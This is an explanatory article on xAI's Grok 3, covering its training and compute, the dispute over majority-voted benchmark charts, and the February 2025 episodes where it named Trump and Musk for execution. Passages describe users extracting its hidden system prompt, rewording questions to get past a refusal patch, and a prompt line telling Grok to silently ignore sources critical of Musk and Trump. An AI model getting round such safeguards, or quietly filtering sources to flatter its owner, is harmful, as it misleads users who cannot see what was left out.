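# Grok 3: its training, its benchmark claims and the controversies of February and March 2025

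## How Grok 3 was trained and what xAI released

Grok 3 is a large language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released on 17 February 2025. A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next, one fragment at a time. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company released the first Grok to a small group of users that November. People could use Grok 3 as a chatbot on Musk's social network X, on grok.com and in phone apps. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and has since taken a new name.

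Musk presented truthfulness as xAI's purpose. At the launch livestream, he said that curiosity about the universe had led xAI to build "a maximally truth-seeking AI", even where the truth is "at odds with what is politically correct", Daily Sabah reported.

Grok 3 competed with GPT-4o, OpenAI's familiar general-purpose chat model, and with three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These were OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released. *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, an essay written for the Interconnects newsletter the day after the launch, placed Grok 3 among the best models then available, about 19 months after xAI's incorporation, but noted that OpenAI had announced better models it had not yet released.

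### From pretraining to Think

A model like Grok 3 gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. The network's internal settings, called weights, start as random numbers. The network predicts the next token (a fragment of text, roughly three quarters of a word) in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, which requires grammar, many facts and some arithmetic.

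Little is known about the text xAI used to train Grok 3. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, xAI had not disclosed the model's architecture, size or training data. Shilov, in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, considered it obvious that the data included posts by X users. Musk promoted the use of synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. Buntz (2025), in *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3*, reported that xAI used it partly to avoid legal trouble over material scraped from the web. Musk also claimed that the model would "reflect" on wrong data and remove it, but xAI didn't publish an explanation of how that would work, so the claim is hard to treat as more than salesmanship.

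xAI then used reinforcement learning to produce the reasoning mode it called Think. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a problem, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In its launch post, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), xAI described this training as unprecedented in scale but did not say what the rule rewarded. For mathematics and programming, a program usually compares the final answer with the known one or tests the code, so nobody has to grade the steps in between.

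Such training can encourage a model to backtrack and check its own work, and xAI reported both behaviours in Grok 3 (Think). Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3. A first attempt adds 50 and 33 and gets 83, and a model without reasoning training may well stop there. A reasoning model might then notice that it counted multiples of 6 twice, backtrack to subtract the 16 of them, and get 67. It might also check its method on the numbers 1 to 6, where the four cases are easy to count by hand. If only 67 earns the reward, attempts that include backtracking and self-checking earn it more often, so training strengthens these habits along with the answer.

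According to xAI's post *Grok 3 Scales Up*, the company trained Grok 3 (Think) "mainly" on maths and coding problems, though some people who followed the launch understood that it had used nothing else. The difference matters because the model also did well on graduate-level science questions. If it was never rewarded for solving a science problem, then reasoning habits from maths and code carry over to other subjects. The result is much less interesting if the training included a few science problems, and the post does not make clear whether it did.

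Users switched on the reasoning mode with a Think button, and the model then spent seconds to minutes on an answer. The operator pays for this computation, called test-time compute, with each question rather than once during training. xAI advertised the reasoning as "completely open" to inspection, which was an overstatement, at least at launch. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, the models showed some of their reasoning and obscured the rest to hinder distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

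A chatbot's replies depend on its system prompt as well as its training. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation and can rewrite in minutes without changing the model's weights. On 18 February, one user extracted a copy of Grok 3's system prompt, which was short. It gave the model's name, listed tools such as searching the web and reading X posts, and included an instruction never to reveal the prompt.

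### Colossus

xAI trained Grok 3 in Memphis, Tennessee, on a computing cluster named Colossus. Its predecessor Grok 2 had run on about 8,000 chips, and builders had quoted Musk 18 to 24 months for a new data centre, as Buntz (2025), in *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’*, recounted from the livestream. So the company took over an abandoned Electrolux appliance factory instead. On 2 September 2024 Musk announced, in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced, that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips were online after 122 days of work. Doubling the cluster took another 92 days.

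Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks* (2025) gives 19 days for the set-up. The 122-day figure most likely covers converting the building and the 19-day figure only installing the machines, though both are very fast.

Electricity was the harder problem. The factory came with 15 megawatts according to Buntz, or 8 according to other accounts, and the full cluster needed about 250. xAI brought in trailer-mounted gas turbines as generators, rented a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States, and used Tesla's Megapack batteries to absorb sudden swings in demand during training. The turbines led to a long dispute with residents over air quality and permits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI models, judged that mobile gas turbines were still the main source of power when xAI trained the next model, Grok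 4.

Getting 100,000 chips to work on one job caused problems. Buntz lists mismatched firmware, tangled network cables and cosmic rays that flip single bits in memory. The chips must all stay synchronized during training, so one fault can spoil the work of the rest.

### How much compute, and on how many chips

xAI and its reporters described the scale of the training in two ways that do not obviously agree. In its launch post xAI claimed "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models", without naming the models. Musk had earlier written of ten times the compute of Grok 2, and at the livestream the figure became 10 to 15 times Grok 2, as SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) reported. Ten times the best rival would be a much bolder claim than ten times one's own last product.

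Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication). That is about 15 times its estimate for Grok 2 (3.0 × 10²⁵) and 12 times its estimate for GPT-4o (3.8 × 10²⁵). The two ratios are close because Grok 2 had used about as much compute as its rivals. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch based its Grok estimates on hardware, training time and public statements by xAI and Musk, so they are not fully independent of the company. Epoch has called xAI's statements on compute "often vague". It inferred the GPT-4o figure from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of about two on average.

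A rough cross-check gives a lower total than Epoch's estimate. Buntz reports a second-hand figure of 200 million chip-hours for Grok 3. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in pretraining, so 200 million hours at full speed would produce 7.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Large training runs rarely get near full speed. At 40 percent, the total is 2.9 × 10²⁶, almost exactly ten times Grok 2's. Epoch's estimate would require 64 percent, or faster arithmetic with fewer bits. A total between 3 and 5 × 10²⁶ seems reasonable, and "10 to 15 times" covers that range.

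*Grok 3 Scales Up* puts the number of H100s used for training at 200,000, while Tom's Hardware puts it at 100,000. The dates suggest that most of the pretraining used 100,000. The first half of Colossus came online at the start of September 2024, and the expansion took another 92 days, so it was finished in early December at the soonest. Pretraining was over by January. The 200 million chip-hours are also consistent with the lower figure, since 100,000 chips would complete them in 83 days. The enlarged cluster could have helped only with the last weeks of pretraining and the reinforcement learning that followed. In February, xAI wrote that it was "preparing to train even larger models on our 200,000 GPU cluster", which reads like a plan for the next model.

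### What users could buy

The Grok 3 family consisted of the full-size Grok 3 and the smaller, faster Grok 3 mini, each with a reasoning version. xAI labelled the full-size reasoning version "Grok 3 Reasoning Beta" in its charts. Interconnects noted that on launch day the mini seemed to have been announced but not released.

DeepSearch was xAI's first agent, a program in which the model runs its own searches of the web and X, reads the results and writes a summary. Another mode, Big Brain, was supposed to use even more computation on hard questions. xAI demonstrated it but never released it to the public. Musk pulled voice mode from the launch because it was "still a little patchy", according to Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot*. When xAI released it later, one of its personalities was labeled "unhinged".

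Thurrott reported that at first only subscribers to Premium+, X's most expensive plan, could use Grok 3. Within hours of the announcement, X raised the plan's price from $22 to $40 a month. A separate subscription, SuperGrok, cost $30 a month and gave subscribers more reasoning queries and more use of DeepSearch. On 20 February xAI opened the model to everyone for what it called a short time, but it never ended that access.

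Developers could not call Grok 3 from their own software until April 2025, when xAI released a paid API. The API cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

By then xAI had advertised a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 1 million tokens, eight times that of its earlier models and enough for several long novels. There is little evidence that customers ever got it. The one long-document test in xAI's post used 128,000 tokens. Microsoft's *Grok 3 Mini*, the Azure cloud listing for the small model, gave a limit of 16,000, with 131,000 (about the size of the old window) "coming soon". Azure's limit for the mini does not prove anything about Grok 3 on xAI's own servers, but if xAI had a working million-token window, it would have had good reason to publish a test of it.

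xAI began selling all this before the model was finished. "Both models are still in training," it wrote, and Musk told viewers to expect imperfections and to wait a week if they wanted something more polished. xAI promised improvements almost daily. Some of the people Buntz quotes from online discussions doubted that xAI could retrain so large a model every day and guessed that it would make lighter adjustments. Grok 3 may therefore have behaved differently in late February than it did at launch, and outsiders had no record of the changes.

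xAI did not publish a model card, which describes how a developer trained and tested a model and what risks it found. The company had released a general risk management framework a week earlier, but that document sets out policy and contains no test results for Grok 3. Interconnects counted four evaluations at launch, while comparable reasoning models had come with ten to twenty. Anyone who later tried to work out why Grok 3 gave a shocking answer had no published record of which refusals xAI had tested.

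### What became of Grok 3

xAI withdrew Grok 3 from its API on 15 May 2026. Under the terms of xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, requests for the old model go to Grok 4.3 with reasoning switched off, at $1.25 and $2.50 per million tokens. Software written for Grok 3 therefore keeps running, on a different model. Grok 3 mini is missing from the list of retirements. By September 2026 xAI had also taken down the documentation page for Grok 3, according to *Grok 3 (retired)*, an online reference entry.

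xAI does not appear to have released the weights of Grok 3, and Epoch AI's *Grok-3 mini* lists the small version as closed too. Musk had said that xAI would open up older models once their successors were stable, and it released the weights of Grok 1 and Grok 2. If the Grok 3 weights were public, outside researchers could still run the model and repeat the disputed conversations.

In April 2026, under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk conceded that xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, as reported in Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). His word was "partly", according to TechRound, and he called distillation general practice among AI companies. Neither report links the admission to a particular version of Grok. It could apply to Grok 3, which xAI trained partly on text from other models. But Buntz describes that text as the output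 of smaller models running on Colossus, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI's models were among the sources.

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity at Colossus to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites Bloomberg in attributing the decision to the delays and mismatched chips the company struggled with when it tried to link the original site to its newer data centres. The contract also covers the second site, Colossus 2, and could reach $84.5 billion, though Anthropic can leave on three months' notice, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese account of Reuters reporting. xAI still uses some of the capacity itself. It trained Grok 4.5 on the same pool that it leases to Anthropic and Google, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July, and may at some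 point have to choose between supplying those customers and using the capacity for its own models.

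## The dispute over xAI's benchmark charts

On 18 February 2025, xAI's account on X called Grok 3 "the world's smartest AI". Wccftech's *xAI claims Grok 3 is the world's smartest AI* (2025) reprinted the post along with early doubts about the benchmarks behind the claim. xAI presented those benchmarks mostly as bar charts, which showed the reasoning versions of Grok 3 scoring higher than OpenAI's o3-mini. Within three days, OpenAI and xAI employees were publicly arguing about whether the charts were honest.

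xAI put its main results in the launch post. Grok 3 (Think) scored 93.3 percent on AIME 2025, 84.6 percent on GPQA and 79.4 percent on LiveCodeBench, and Grok 3 mini scored 95.8 percent on AIME 2024. AIME is an American school mathematics competition. Each paper has 15 questions with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, there are two papers a year, and the median entrant gets only four to six questions right, according to Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

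### One answer or sixty-four

The dispute was about how many attempts each model had at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model gets right with one attempt at each. For cons@64, which uses majority voting, the model answers each problem 64 times and only its most common answer counts. Pass@64 counts a problem as solved if any of the 64 answers is right, so it only works if someone already knows the right answer. People easily confuse these measures, and Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) had to add a correction after using "pass@" for majority voting.

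Suppose a model gets a problem right 40 percent of the time and gives each of twelve wrong answers 5 percent of the time. In 64 attempts, the right answer turns up about 26 times and each wrong one about 3 times, so the right answer wins the vote almost every time. Voting therefore raises the model's expected score on that problem from 40 percent to nearly 100.

Voting can also lower a model's score. If the model answers a problem correctly 30 percent of the time but makes one particular mistake 45 percent of the time, the mistake gets about 29 of the 64 votes and the right answer about 19, and the right answer wins only about 8 percent of the time. On pass@64 the model would get full credit for both problems.

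OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that voting raised o1's score from 74.4 to 83.3 percent on AIME 2024 but only from 77.3 to 78.0 percent on GPQA, where its score on the biology questions fell slightly. GPQA's questions are multiple-choice, so wrong answers are split among only a few options and can more easily outvote the correct one.

xAI's post attached the label cons@64 to the AIME 2025 score alone, so a reader could easily take the other scores for single attempts. They were not. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a table comparing its Gemini 2.5 Pro with other models, using the scores their developers had reported. For Grok 3 it listed two scores on several tests and explained that the higher one came from a majority vote of 64. Those higher scores include xAI's 84.6 on GPQA. An earlier version of the Google DeepMind table also gives 79.4 on LiveCodeBench as a result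 of "multiple attempts". How xAI held a vote on computer programs is less clear, since two correct programs rarely have identical text. It may have grouped programs that gave the same output.

Grok 3 mini's 95.8 percent also depended on extra computation. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, the model's scores rose substantially when xAI gave it an unspecified amount of additional computation, most likely the same 64 votes.

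### Cheating, or the same method?

In the AIME 2025 chart, each Grok bar had a solid part for the single-attempt score and a lighter segment on top for the gain from voting. The bar for o3-mini-high, which is o3-mini set to its highest reasoning effort, had no lighter segment. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* says o3-mini-high's score of 86.6 came from MathArena, a site that tests models on recent mathematics competitions. The article also gives Grok 3 mini's two scores on that exam. The other o3-mini-high scores below come from PromptLayer's *Grok 3 vs o3 comparison*, which took them from the livestream charts.

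| Test | Grok 3 (Think), one attempt | Grok 3 (Think), highest score | Grok 3 mini (Think), one attempt | Grok 3 mini (Think), highest score | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 77.3 | 93.3 | 82 | 90.8 | 86.6 |
| GPQA | 80.2 | 84.6 | above 80 | 84 | 80 |
| LiveCodeBench | 70.6 | 79.4 | above 74 | 80.4 | 74 |

Both Grok models beat o3-mini-high on AIME 2025 if the lighter segments are counted, but without them o3-mini-high comes first and the full-size Grok 3 comes last of the three. The margins are small in either case. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so xAI's lead of 93.3 to 86.6 amounts to two problems.

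Readers noticed the lighter segments at once. On 18 February an X user called "wh" wrote that if the segments showed the best of several attempts, Grok 3's reasoning was at about the level of o1, which would put xAI some nine months behind OpenAI. The comparison with o1, at least, was reasonable, since on single attempts Grok 3 (Think) scored 80.2 to o1's 77.3 on GPQA and 76.0 to o1's 78.2 on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images.

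Two days later Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, wrote of "incentives for the grok team to cheat and deceive". He called Grok 3 "genuinely a decent model" but claimed that "o3-mini is better in every eval". Igor Babuschkin of xAI answered, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used". LatestLY (2025) reproduced the posts.

Power's claim about the scores goes too far. On single attempts, o3-mini-high did beat the full-size Grok 3 on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. The two were level on GPQA, where the 0.2-point gap is less than half a question out of 198. But Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini-high on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench without extra computation, as *Grok 3 Scales Up* pointed out. Because o3-mini cannot process images, it had no MMMU score.

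xAI may even have been generous to o3-mini on two tests. Its charts gave o3-mini-high 87 on AIME 2024 and 80 on GPQA, whereas the text descriptions of the charts in the o3-mini announcement by OpenAI (2025) give 83.6 and 77.0. Perhaps OpenAI revised its results. Or perhaps, on AIME 2024, the 87 already included voting, because OpenAI's chart for that test had shaded regions for a majority vote of 64. If the lower GPQA figure is the right one, Grok 3 (Think) won that test on single attempts too.

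Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had published the same kind of chart. OpenAI's launch post for o1 used solid bars for pass@1 and shading for the majority-vote score, and its o3-mini announcement did the same for AIME 2024. But those charts compared OpenAI's models with one another, and the o1 post gave both scores even for the weakest model, GPT-4o (9.3 and 13.4 percent on AIME 2024). xAI compared its models with a competitor's and gave the majority-vote score only for its own, which is an important difference in method.

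xAI could have avoided the problem by running o3-mini with the same 64-answer vote. That takes 1,920 answers on AIME 2025, and OpenAI had begun opening the model to outside developers on 31 January. If xAI could not get access, it could have ranked the models by their solid bars, which showed single-attempt scores. "Cheat" still seems too strong for a chart that kept those scores visible, but the chart was misleading. So was the post, whose text gave the voted GPQA and LiveCodeBench scores without labelling them as voted.

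### What a score costs

Teortaxes, an X user and open fan of DeepSeek, redrew the comparison with consensus scores for nearly all the models. Some readers took the new chart as an attack on OpenAI and others as an attack on xAI, and Teortaxes joked that it was really "DeepSeek propaganda". Teortaxes thought Grok looked good in it, and that o3-mini-high's pass@1 score deserved more scrutiny. That complaint has some merit, because a model at high effort can write a very long chain of reasoning before it answers, so one attempt may use as much computation as several attempts by another model.

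Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, had argued more broadly the day after the launch that, without details of the shaded regions, nobody knew how much each model's score had cost to produce. At the $15 per million output tokens that xAI later charged developers for Grok 3, one 10,000-token answer costs 15 cents and 64 cost $9.60. Someone who pressed the Think button presumably got one attempt, so the 77.3 percent score is a better guide to the product's performance than the 93.3 percent score.

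xAI had stronger evidence in a table that caused much less argument, the one for Grok 3 with reasoning switched off. There it scored 52.2 percent on AIME 2024, against 39.2 for DeepSeek-V3, the best of the competitors with a score, and 75.4 on GPQA, against 65.0 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives GPT-4o 9.3 on AIME 2024, the same as OpenAI's own single-attempt score, so xAI had not marked that competitor down. Grok 3's lead was not universal. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Google's Gemini 2.0 was slightly ahead, by 44.3 to 43.6.

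### The Chatbot Arena score

xAI also advertised a score of 1402 on Chatbot Arena, which has nothing to do with cons@64. Visitors to the site type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they find more helpful, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. An early version of Grok 3, entered under the codename "chocolate", came first in every category.

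Grok 3 ranked first in every category, but its lead was small. It was rated about 20 points above the next model. The formula predicts that a model rated *d* points above another will win a share of votes equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is 52.9 percent for a 20-point lead. Lambert's estimate of "something like 51%" was a little low.

Votes also measure which answers people like, and those aren't always correct. Lambert noted that the site tends to favour models that rarely refuse requests, which would suit xAI's aims for Grok. He added that Gemini 2.0 Pro had topped every category a few weeks earlier. Grok 3 had lost first place by 25 March, when Buntz (2025) reported in *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Pro model tops LMArena by close to 40 points* that Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first. Soon afterwards, *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* listed the new leader at 1437, a version of GPT-4o at 1406 and Grok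 3 still at 1402.

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* raised a more serious criticism of the leaderboard. It reported that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Ratings depend partly on luck, so the best of many tries will overstate how good the model is. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, five times Grok 3's lead. The researchers also entered private versions on the real site and found that scores could rise even when the models were identical.

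The paper named Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. xAI tested at least one version anonymously, under the name "chocolate", but it is unclear whether it tested others. The criticism is therefore a reason to doubt any narrow lead on the site, but it does not show that xAI inflated its own.

### Tests by outsiders

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, got early access to Grok 3 and tried it for about two hours. He judged Grok 3 with Think to be roughly level with OpenAI's strongest models and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's R1. In one test he uploaded the paper on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and asked how much computation was used to train GPT-2. The paper doesn't give the amount of training text in tokens, so answering required an estimate. Grok 3 with Think succeeded, while o1-pro, which came with OpenAI's $200-a-month plan, failed. But Grok 3 couldn't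 decode a message hidden in an emoji, and without Think it found only three of the four Ls in "LOLLAPALOOZA". Karpathy warned that it was very early and that answers vary from one attempt to the next.

Before the launch, Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, posted his ranking of the best models for coding on X, placing Grok 3 below several OpenAI models. De Kraker said that xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, and he resigned. The ranking was one person's opinion about an unfinished model, so it is weak evidence about Grok 3's quality. The episode is better evidence of how xAI treated an employee who publicly ranked its product below a competitor's.

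Systematic testing was not possible until the API was released in April, and the results were respectable but not the best. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Grok 3 scores 137 and Grok 3 mini scores 140. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025)* lists scores of 141 for both the model OpenAI released in December 2024 and the one Anthropic released in February 2025, and 144 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

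On a practice exam modelled on AIME, Epoch AI measured 78 percent for Grok 3 mini and 56 percent for the full-size Grok 3. The larger model probably scored lower because it ran without its reasoning mode in the API. Its score was close to the 52.2 percent xAI had reported on AIME 2024 with reasoning off, and far below the 77.3 percent xAI claimed on AIME 2025 with reasoning on. If the API version did run without reasoning, outsiders could not use it to check the 93.3 percent that started the argument.

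Without its reasoning mode, Grok 3 also scored 53.3 percent on Aider's independent test of code editing, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and behind R1's 56.9 percent. Grok 3 mini did better for its price. In *Which AI reasoning model is best*, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests models on visual puzzles, suggested it to developers who wanted a cheap improvement over models without reasoning. The gain in accuracy was modest, and every system the foundation tested failed on its harder set of puzzles.

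AIME 2025 no longer separates the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* lists a top score of 99.0 percent, based on the company's own testing.

### How later launches presented scores

When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it stressed that its results came without majority voting, and its comparison table separated single from multiple attempts. Musk was less cautious. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported that he called Grok 4 "the smartest AI in the world" at its launch that July.

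xAI's presentation had changed considerably by August 2026, judging by the launch table for Grok 4.6 described in Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026). The table compared four models on ten benchmarks, and competitors had the best score on seven. According to its footnote, xAI used "the best of self-reported or publicly available results" for each competitor. That rule favours the competitors, whereas the AIME 2025 chart had favoured Grok. Readers can still confuse single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores, because a company's best published score may be either.

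## The answers that Trump and Musk deserved death, and the changes to Grok's instructions

On launch day Musk promised that Grok 3 would be more "based" than its predecessor, according to Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*. The word is slang for holding opinions without caring whom they offend. When users asked about politics, Grok 3 did give blunt opinions, but many were hostile to Musk and his ally Donald Trump. Within a week xAI had changed the model's system prompt twice in response and undone one of the changes.

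### The question and the answers

The controversy began when a data scientist posted a screenshot on X, according to Deccan Herald's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok names Tesla CEO, Donald Trump* (2025). *Elon Musk's AI said he and Trump deserve the death penalty*, by Peters in The Verge, quotes the prompt. The user asked Grok who it would be "if any one person in America alive today deserved the death penalty" for their actions. The user also told Grok not to search or go by "what you think I might want to hear", and ended with "Answer with one full name." Grok answered "Jeffrey Epstein". When the user pointed out that Epstein, a convicted sex offender, was dead, Grok changed its answer to "Donald Trump".

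Peters got the same two names, then asked instead who deserved the death penalty "based solely on their influence over public discourse and ...". Grok answered "Elon Musk". ChatGPT refused a similar question, saying that naming someone "would be both ethically and legally problematic". Igor Babuschkin, xAI's engineering lead, called Grok's answers a "really terrible and bad failure".

Both questions assume that somebody deserves to die and ask for one name, which leaves no room for "nobody". An instruction to reply with one name makes any other kind of reply, including a refusal, very unlikely. Suppose that without that instruction a model would decline 95 times in 100, name one politician twice, and name three other people once each. If the refusals are removed, the politician gets two of the remaining five answers. If the software always picks the most likely answer, it will name the politician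 every time, though the model itself has not shifted toward the view that this person should die.

Grok's answers also depended heavily on the wording. Epstein died in 2019, so the first answer did not meet the condition that the person be alive. It seems to reflect association with a notorious name more than judgement. The Verge's variant came close to describing Musk, who owned a social network and ran several technology companies, so the model may have done little more than match the description to him.

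When another user asked Grok why it had named Trump, it listed the Capitol riot, his attempts to overturn the 2020 election, and allegations of fraud, tax evasion and sexual misconduct. Grok wrote the list after it had given the name, and could probably have produced one for someone else, so the list doesn't show that it weighed these reasons before choosing Trump.

The answers still showed that xAI had either not trained Grok 3 to refuse such questions or not trained it well enough, since it would name a person for execution where ChatGPT would not. Without a model card, outsiders couldn't tell which. The model also seems to have linked Trump with serious wrongdoing more strongly than it linked most living Americans. A better test of its politics would allow "nobody" as an answer, repeat the question many times, and include the opposite question, such as who most deserves a medal.

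In 2026, Musk promoted Grok by sharing a post in which several chatbots had to answer yes or no to whether Trump is racist. Fox News reported that Grok answered "No", Gemini replied that the matter was not so simple, and Claude and ChatGPT declined to choose. Grok's forced "No" is no better evidence of the model's views than its answer of "Donald Trump" was in 2025.

### Why users got different names

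Grok did not name Trump to everyone who asked about the death penalty. Two days earlier, users who asked who spread the most misinformation on X had also received different answers, some of them "Elon Musk". TBPN Digest's *Grok 3 tells different users different things* (2025), a summary of a technology show, attributed the variation to personalisation, theorising that Grok drew on each user's X feed and repeated users' own opinions back to them.

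The theory is unconfirmed and, in its strongest form, implausible. The digest describes Grok 3 as fine-tuned on each user's timeline, which would mean adjusting the model's weights separately for every user before it answered. Adding a user's recent posts to the prompt would take far less computation, and Grok apparently did use people's last ten posts when they asked for a joke.

Even that milder version doesn't fit the evidence well. The Verge got the same names in the same order as the data scientist, presumably from an account with a different feed. Ben Hylak, one of the users who got "Donald Trump", had spread a claim that he was behind Jaguar's rebranding, yet Grok credited an internal team at the carmaker. The digest argues that Grok would have repeated the claim if Hylak had posted it several times recently, but that is a guess.

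Chance and wording can explain most of the variation. Chatbots usually choose among likely words partly at random, so the same question can produce different names. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) noted that the replies changed with the phrasing and that some defended Musk and Trump. People are also more likely to share a shocking answer than a dull one, so the screenshots posted on X were a poor sample of what Grok usually wrote.

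### The first change: a line about the death penalty

xAI patched the problem on Friday 21 February by adding a line to the system prompt that had not been there the day before. Al-Sibai, in *Elon Musk's Grok 3 Was Told to Ignore Sources*, reported the wording. If a user asked who deserved the death penalty or deserved to die, Grok was to tell them that "as an AI you are not allowed to make that choice". Babuschkin shared a screenshot of Grok giving that reply.

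The line works because the model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one text, and it is much more likely to refuse when the message resembles the case the line describes. But the line doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still has the associations that led it to name Trump, and a question the line doesn't cover can still trigger them.

Users soon got around the instruction by slightly rewording the question, and some got past the refusal with the original wording after pressing Grok a little. The ban on choosing who should die also did not cover other questions about the same people. eWeek reported that Grok had named Trump, Musk and Vice President JD Vance as the three people doing the most harm to America. Early users also easily got past the model's refusals on other subjects.

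The patch was a reasonable first response, since retraining would have taken much longer and could have unintentionally changed other behaviour. According to The Decoder, xAI promised a permanent fix once it had found the root cause, but it does not appear to have published one.

### The second change: sources to ignore

Over the same weekend, an X user asked Grok who the biggest disinformation spreader on the site was and told it to print its instructions. They included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Wyatt Walls, an X user who writes about AI and law, shared screenshots, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Chatbots can invent instructions when asked for them, but Babuschkin confirmed that this one was real.

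The instruction to discard sources was also a more serious intervention than the death-penalty line, which made Grok openly refuse to answer. Discarding sources leaves users with a normal-looking answer and no sign that anything is missing.

The instruction mainly affected what Grok took from its searches, since a model can't ignore what it learned in training. Walls still got a profane reply in which Grok told Musk and Trump that they posted wild claims. After xAI removed the instruction, Nolan (2025) asked Grok about Musk for *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Grok answered, "Yes, Elon Musk amplifies disinformation", but added that he was not "the top dog in some grand disinformation scheme".

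Babuschkin gave his explanation in a series of posts on 23 and 24 February. He said that an employee who came from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. He also said that Musk "was not involved at any point" and that xAI reverted the change immediately after users pointed it out. According to eWeek, he added that the employee had seen the negative posts on X and thought the line would help, and that code reviewers had missed it.

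Critics did not think this cleared the company. Benjamin De Kraker, the engineer who had left xAI over his ranking of coding models, asked whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. Another X user dismissed the story as damage control, and Javi Soto, an engineer at OpenAI, objected to a manager blaming an employee in public.

The critics have the stronger argument even if every detail of Babuschkin's account is true. A company decides who can edit its chatbot's instructions and who checks the edits, so it is responsible when a newcomer changes them for all its users. If reviewers missed the line, more than one person failed. The employee's motive is also a weak defense for xAI, because someone who saw embarrassing posts about the owner and tried to stop them may have correctly judged what the company wanted. No public evidence shows that Musk ordered the change.

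Babuschkin was counting "immediately" from when users complained. How long the line had been active before that is not public.

Babuschkin had a stronger point about openness. He wrote that xAI did not protect its system prompts so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do, and users did catch the problem. But the prompt also told Grok never to reveal it. Babuschkin explained that this was only meant to stop Grok from reciting its instructions when nobody had asked. An instruction to reveal them only on request would have done that without contradicting the policy of openness. In July 2025 the software developer Simon Willison noted that the most powerful version of Grok 4 refused to show its prompt, and that Babuschkin's post about not protecting prompts was gone.

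By 13 April, Grok no longer named Musk or Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X. It answered that the largest source was hard to identify and questioned the definition of misinformation, much as Musk did. The Decoder found that both Grok 2 and Grok 3 kept to this position through rewordings and follow-up questions, and inferred that xAI had changed the behaviour deliberately. That seems likely, because two separately trained models are unlikely to have reached the same position by accident. New instructions shared by both would be the simplest explanation. If so, the change was more thorough than the February patch.

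### Why Grok criticised its owner

The simplest explanation is that the answers reflect ordinary web text. In pretraining, a model learns which names appear alongside which accusations, and journalists and fact-checkers have written a great deal about false claims by Trump and Musk. eWeek noted that, before the 2024 election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted at least 87 posts by Musk promoting election claims that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. Live search adds more of this material. Grok 3 was critical on so many subjects that deliberate poisoning of the training data, which some people suspected, is a poor explanation.

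The pattern also predated Grok 3. Three weeks before the launch, Morris (2025) reported in *Is Elon Musk a good person?* that Grok answered no to that question and cited misinformation and labour practices at his companies. According to The Decoder, earlier research had placed Grok 2 further to the left than ChatGPT. The cause of the February 2025 answers was therefore probably not specific to one training run.

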